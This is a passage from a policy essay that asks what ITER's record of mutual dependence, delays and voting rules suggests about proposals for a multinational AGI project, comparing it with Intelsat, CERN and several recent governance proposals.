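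Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) asked for much more in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Their consortium would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else. They cited ITER as a precedent for states running a joint scientific facility. ITER's example supports the shared laboratory but not the ban, because its members kept their own fusion programmes, and two of them are now racing each other.

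*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) makes a narrower, financial argument that states might pool resources for AI compute, as they have for scientific projects whose fixed costs are too high for one state to fund alone. ITER's origins fit this argument well, but its later history fits less well because sharing the cost did not keep it down.

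Rufo Guerreschi, who campaigns for a global treaty on AI, proposed a public-benefit AI laboratory that a coalition of states would own and govern. He treated ITER as a precedent for governments jointly financing and running a very large technical venture.

All four proposals used ITER as an illustration rather than a case study. The first three appeared before the ITER Organization announced its latest delay in June 2024. By then the war in Ukraine had put ITER through its hardest political test yet, which would have been better evidence for the proposals than the mere existence of the project.

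### Why the members stay

All seven members have stayed in ITER, but a sceptic could still doubt that this counts as success. Each member makes parts that the others need. A member that left would lose much of the benefit of what it had already spent and would still have to pay its construction debts. The United States alone had contributed more than $2.9 billion by 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. Members might therefore stay even if the project were going badly.

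At a congress in St Petersburg in December 2026, Bécoulet said that the project was impossible without Russia because nobody else supplies the parts that Russia makes. If the expected deliveries did not come, he said, "we will get stuck, we will stop". Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026) took the quotation from the state news agency TASS. Bécoulet was a guest in Russia and had reason to flatter his hosts. His claim also doesn't prove that no other member could make the parts, since members can replace one another if they have enough time and money. In 2016 South Korea took over two vessel sectors that Europe had been due to make.

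The project's history supports the sceptic's explanation. When the United States left in the late 1990s, ITER was still a design, with no binding construction agreement. No member has left since they signed one and began making parts, although relations between some of them are far worse than in the 1990s. This suggests that contracts and hardware keep members in the project at least as much as goodwill does. It doesn't show whether the contracts or the hardware matter more, because both came at about the same time.

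Defenders of the model can reply that rivals should aim for such dependence in a joint project. Rivals do not trust each other's promises, so they need an arrangement in which a member that leaves also harms itself. On this view, the contributions in kind, which did much to make ITER slow and expensive, also made it politically durable. A project funded in cash would be cheaper to manage, but a member could leave it by stopping its payments.

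This is a good reply to the charge that ITER's survival means nothing. It answers Lapenko less well, because the dependence that keeps a rival from leaving also keeps the other members from removing it after it starts a war. Dependence also does more to keep members in the project than to sustain their effort, as the proposed American budget cut shows.

The dependence will also weaken as the reactor nears completion. World Nuclear News describes Europe's final vessel sector as the last large component to reach the site, although Bécoulet says Russia still has important parts to deliver. Once those parts are in France, a member can no longer stop the project by withholding them. A member's main leverage will then be its vote and its share of the operating costs.

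## Which lessons carry over to a joint AI project

ITER's members depend on one another's parts, which has kept them together but slowed them down. Members of a joint AI project would contribute chips, data and researchers instead of magnets and vessel sectors. AI moves much faster than fusion, and the members would have more to lose by sharing.

### Speed

Repairs stopped module assembly at ITER for two years, and AI can change a great deal in that time. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues published Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions from many disciplines, on which the best model then scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but an AI project that paused for as long as ITER's assembly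 would have fallen far behind.

Even in fusion, a design that takes decades to build can go out of date. Heninger (2025), in *Racing Towards Fusion and AI*, reports that materials scientists at MIT discovered in 2018 how to put a high-temperature superconductor on a metal tape. Magnets made from this tape can produce fields twice as strong as ITER's, so a reactor needs only about an eighth of the volume and costs about an eighth as much. Private investors could then afford to fund fusion. ITER's members had already divided up the work on its magnets in 2006 and could hardly start again.

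International projects can start faster than ITER, which took 21 years to get from the Geneva summit to a signed agreement. Intelsat, a body that the United States and its allies founded to run a global satellite network, took three years. President Kennedy announced the plan in May 1961, the founders signed interim agreements in August 1964, and their satellites covered the globe by 1969. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons for this speed. The United States was in a hurry, it negotiated with a small group of allies, and the interim agreements left the hardest disputes for later. The United States also kept the talks out of the United Nations, partly for fear that the Soviet Union would stall them. Intelsat is therefore evidence that allies can move quickly behind one dominant country, but rivals would probably take longer.

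### Could slowness be an advantage?

If advanced AI is dangerous, a slow project might be better than a fast one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* lists bureaucracy as a disadvantage of merging AI companies into one project, because bureaucracy could shrink the American lead over China. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the bureaucracy was the most important point in favour of a merger, since it would slow AI down massively. One author replied that he did not want bureaucracy that slows everything indiscriminately and makes people less competent.

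One participant cited fusion as a field that centralisation had slowed. In the 1960s many groups were trying different designs and learning quickly. Then, on this account, the advocates of one very large tokamak won most of the government money for half a century, and nobody found out whether other designs were better. Another participant thought the difficulty of fusion had caused the centralisation, because researchers had to pool their money until magnets, electronics and manufacturing improved. A third asked why nobody had tried ceramic superconductors in tokamaks in the 1990s.

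Heninger partly answers that last question. Scientists had known about high-temperature superconductors for decades, but most were brittle specks that nobody could build with. This supports the view that better materials had to come first, at least for tokamaks. It does not show whether a different kind of reactor would have succeeded sooner with more funding.

Even if centralisation slows a field, the delay is useful only if people spend it on safety. Repairing ITER's cooling pipes delayed the project but did little for safety, whereas the French regulator held up assembly to protect staff from radiation. An AI project would need delays like the regulator's, in which researchers see a warning sign, stop and investigate.

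The philosopher William MacAskill tries to provide for this in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable once AI systems are rapidly improving their successors. To make a pause feasible, he would first put the project well ahead by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that these larger runs would bring AGI sooner.

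A pause also achieves little if other developers carry on. ITER's members kept their national fusion programmes, and an AI project on the same terms would leave every company and government free to overtake it. Bostrom (2025) makes this point about a "CERN for AGI" in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, and thinks it would need a binding agreement to stop rival projects. MacAskill's proposal would ban rival projects by its members.

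Having fewer projects could be safer regardless of their speed. Another reader of the Forethought paper on a single Western project compared each attempt at AGI to a draw from an urn that contains some disastrous AI systems. More projects mean more draws, and one bad draw could be enough. An author replied that one responsible company could also help everyone, for instance by finding a way to make AI safe and sharing it. The reader doubted that companies would give away something so valuable. A joint project could make sharing a condition of membership, as ITER does for inventions, but only its members would have to comply.

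### Contributions in kind

Many of ITER's overruns arose because a change to one part forced changes to its neighbours, and a late magnet can hold up a whole reactor. An AI project should have less trouble of this kind, because other data centres can keep running when one is late, and engineers can use the same chips to train many different models.

ITER credits each part at a price that the members fixed in advance. That rule would suit chips badly, because they lose value quickly. A member that delivered its chips two years late would get full credit for hardware that had become much less useful. An AI project would have to value chips when they arrive, and keep asking for more of them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the hardware for a leading AI cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in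 2025, although it warns that such figures are unreliable. On those numbers, a member that supplied a tenth of the hardware for a leading cluster in 2025 would have contributed $300 million, which would cover about 1.5% of the hardware for the 2028 cluster.

Interchangeable contributions would also do less to hold the members together. ITER would struggle to replace Russia's parts, but an AI project that lost one member's ordinary chips could buy others. But Forethought's Intelsat report describes two companies further back in the supply chain as currently irreplaceable: TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and ASML, a Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need. Their home countries could have the kind of leverage that ITER's members have over one another. Other countries would need a different reason to stay, such as access to the finished models.

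Members might still insist on having a data centre at home, just as Spain got ITER's European purchasing agency after losing its bid to host the reactor. MacAskill would put half of the project's data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Besides creating local jobs, this would make it harder for the United States to seize the project, because the leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down.

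CERN avoids many of these problems by collecting cash from its member states, according to their national income, and doing most of its own buying. But contributions in kind can also work. Universities and institutes from dozens of countries contributed much of the large detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider in kind, and physicists used those detectors to find the Higgs boson in 2012. It probably helped that the physicists who built the detectors also wanted the data from them.

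Early Intelsat found a compromise in which members invested money and received contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their companies were competitive on price and quality. At ITER, by contrast, members took on difficult parts partly because their industries needed the practice. Intelsat's rule would save an AI project money, but most of the hardware contracts would probably go to companies in a few countries. As Abecassis and colleagues note, in practice computing power means American chips. Countries that joined to build up their own industries might find this hard to accept.

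### Who decides

ITER has weighted voting too, but its members do not use it for their most important decisions.

| Project | Largest member's votes | Ordinary decisions | Most important decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER during construction | Euratom: 3 of 9 | Consensus or, failing that, 6 of 9 votes | Unanimity |
| Intelsat from 1964 | United States: 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | Weighted vote | The US votes plus 12.5% from other members |
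| MacAskill's plan | United States: 52% | Simple majority | Two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members |

One of ITER's worst problems is that a single member can block a budget indefinitely, and the members have left the 2024 cost proposal unapproved for two years. Intelsat had a remedy for this problem, though Forethought's Intelsat report does not discuss ITER. If Intelsat's members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the United States needed only 8.5% of the vote from other members instead of 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the European members could delay a budget but not block it indefinitely. Intelsat's members still made most decisions unanimously, perhaps because none of them had much to gain by holding out.

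The other members accepted American control partly because it was temporary. The agreements that replaced the interim ones in 1973 capped the American share of the vote at 40%. Under them, COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, also began to hand over its role. An AI project might not get the chance to rebalance power this way if the most important decisions came in its first few years.

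MacAskill would give the United States a majority but require wider consent for decisions such as deploying a model or choosing the values developers train it to follow. He calls his plan work in progress, and its voting rules have a gap. Companies could buy shares from the last 23% but could not vote. If they bought all 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, slightly more than two-thirds. It would then need only the consent of enough founding members, a condition he includes in his summary but omits from his draft treaty.

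His project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It could penalise a late supplier under a contract, which the ITER Organization cannot do to a domestic agency. Penalties would help but would not guarantee punctuality. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, favours an American-led partnership modelled on the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies and a main contractor, Lockheed Martin. He acknowledges that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overruns.

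An American majority would also make it harder to bring in rivals. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. China could see a 52% American vote the same way. MacAskill would invite China to join, but not as a founding member, because he presumes that the United States would refuse. ITER's unanimity rule is slow, but it assures China and Russia that the other members cannot outvote them on the most important matters. A project that included rivals and made decisions quickly would have to reassure those rivals in some other way.

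### Would rivals share at all?

ITER's founders could share their fusion research because it had no near-term military or commercial payoff. AI has both kinds of payoff, and private companies lead its development. Belfield sees this as a "serious disanalogy" with ITER and CERN, and thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable.

AI is also easier to steal than a fusion reactor, because a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, would have the whole model. Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from all over the world could prevent this. MacAskill proposes, "if technically feasible", encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founding members, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of those members agreed.

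ITER's rules on knowledge would also fit AI badly, because they give members only weak rights to what a supplier knew before it took on the work. Leading AI companies rely mainly on trade secrets, according to Abecassis and colleagues, and many of those secrets would predate the project.

Heninger, who worked in the fusion industry before he turned to AI policy, thinks that racing is a choice. He argues that AI companies face similar incentives to those in fusion but have a more competitive culture. In 1969, for example, Soviet physicists invited British colleagues to Moscow to check the temperature in their tokamak, and today Commonwealth Fusion Systems sells its superconducting tape to competing start-ups. Several commenters on his essay disagreed. One wrote that being first matters much more in AI, because a leading system could help build its successor and extend its lead. Another recalled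 that AI researchers had cooperated too, until the language model GPT-3 led many of them to believe that their goals were within reach.

Recent events in fusion support the commenters' view. As commercial fusion has begun to look closer, China and the United States have cooperated less on it outside ITER. ITER's members agreed to share when commercial use was distant, whereas governments would have to make a similar agreement on AI after its commercial use had begun.

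Safety research may be easier to share than the models themselves. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an international monopoly on advanced AI would face obstacles that have long frustrated plans for international control of atomic energy. But they think joint work on safety might succeed even if other initiatives fail, because each side benefits if whoever deploys superintelligence first knows how to make it safe. Joint safety work still requires trust, however. Hatz cites Ding's research on nuclear safety, which found that countries risk exposing sensitive information when they share complex safety technology. The easiest starting point for a joint project would therefore be research that its members could publish without revealing how their best models work.

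### A partnership without the United States and China

Abecassis and colleagues avoid the rivalry between the United States and China by leaving both out of their proposed partnership. It is for "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and some data centres but are too small to keep up with the two leaders alone. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%. They list ITER alongside CERN, Airbus, Intelsat and the Human Genome Project as precedents with strengths and weaknesses, but do not say which weaknesses they see in ITER.

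Parts of the proposed design would nevertheless address ITER's problems. The project would have fewer core facilities than member countries, so that the best researchers work together. Its appointed leaders would be free to run it under the members' oversight, a freedom ITER's Director-General lacked. It would also fund many small experiments and a few large training runs, so one failed component could not stop everything, as it can at ITER.

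Abecassis and colleagues leave the harder bargains to the founding members. There will be fewer facilities than members, so some countries will get none and will probably ask for compensation, as Japan did when it lost the bid to host ITER. The proposal keeps ITER's contributions in kind and suggests that each member's access could depend on how much it gives, but it does not explain how to compare the value of a data set with that of a data centre. It also does not say how members would approve a larger budget. If one government could refuse the money, giving the project's leaders autonomy would be of little use. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, so the members might have to agree to more than double their spending every year.

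The partnership would also have little room for delay. Its members could download open models for free instead, and Abecassis and colleagues give estimates that these trail the best closed models by anywhere from three months to more than six. If the partnership fell a year behind schedule, its members might end up with worse AI than they could have downloaded. Abecassis and colleagues reply that licences can forbid military use, and that governments may stop companies from releasing their most capable models. Those are good reasons to want an alternative to open models, but an alternative that arrived late would still not be competitive.

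Leaving the United States and China out of a joint AI project should make it easier to agree, but it also makes ITER's political record less relevant. Airbus, which European countries built up together, is a closer precedent. The project would still need American chips, so the United States could obstruct it from outside.

### Shared ownership without joint construction

Bostrom proposes that countries pool ownership instead of building anything together. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world, including America's rivals, could buy shares in them. A single country might be able to own up to 20%. Governments would promise not to seize the companies, which could place data centres in several countries to make seizure harder. He argues this would be quicker to set up than a treaty organisation because it relies on existing company law and private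 money.

A company with international shareholders would avoid ITER's disputes over who makes which part. Rivals would also gain something from the leader's success, which Bostrom thinks might make them race a little less, though not enough at present to give up their own projects. But the host government could still restrict what the company sold abroad, and would collect most of the tax. Shareholders would receive profits and votes, but they would not learn how to build frontier models. ITER's members were willing to pay extra to learn how to build reactors.
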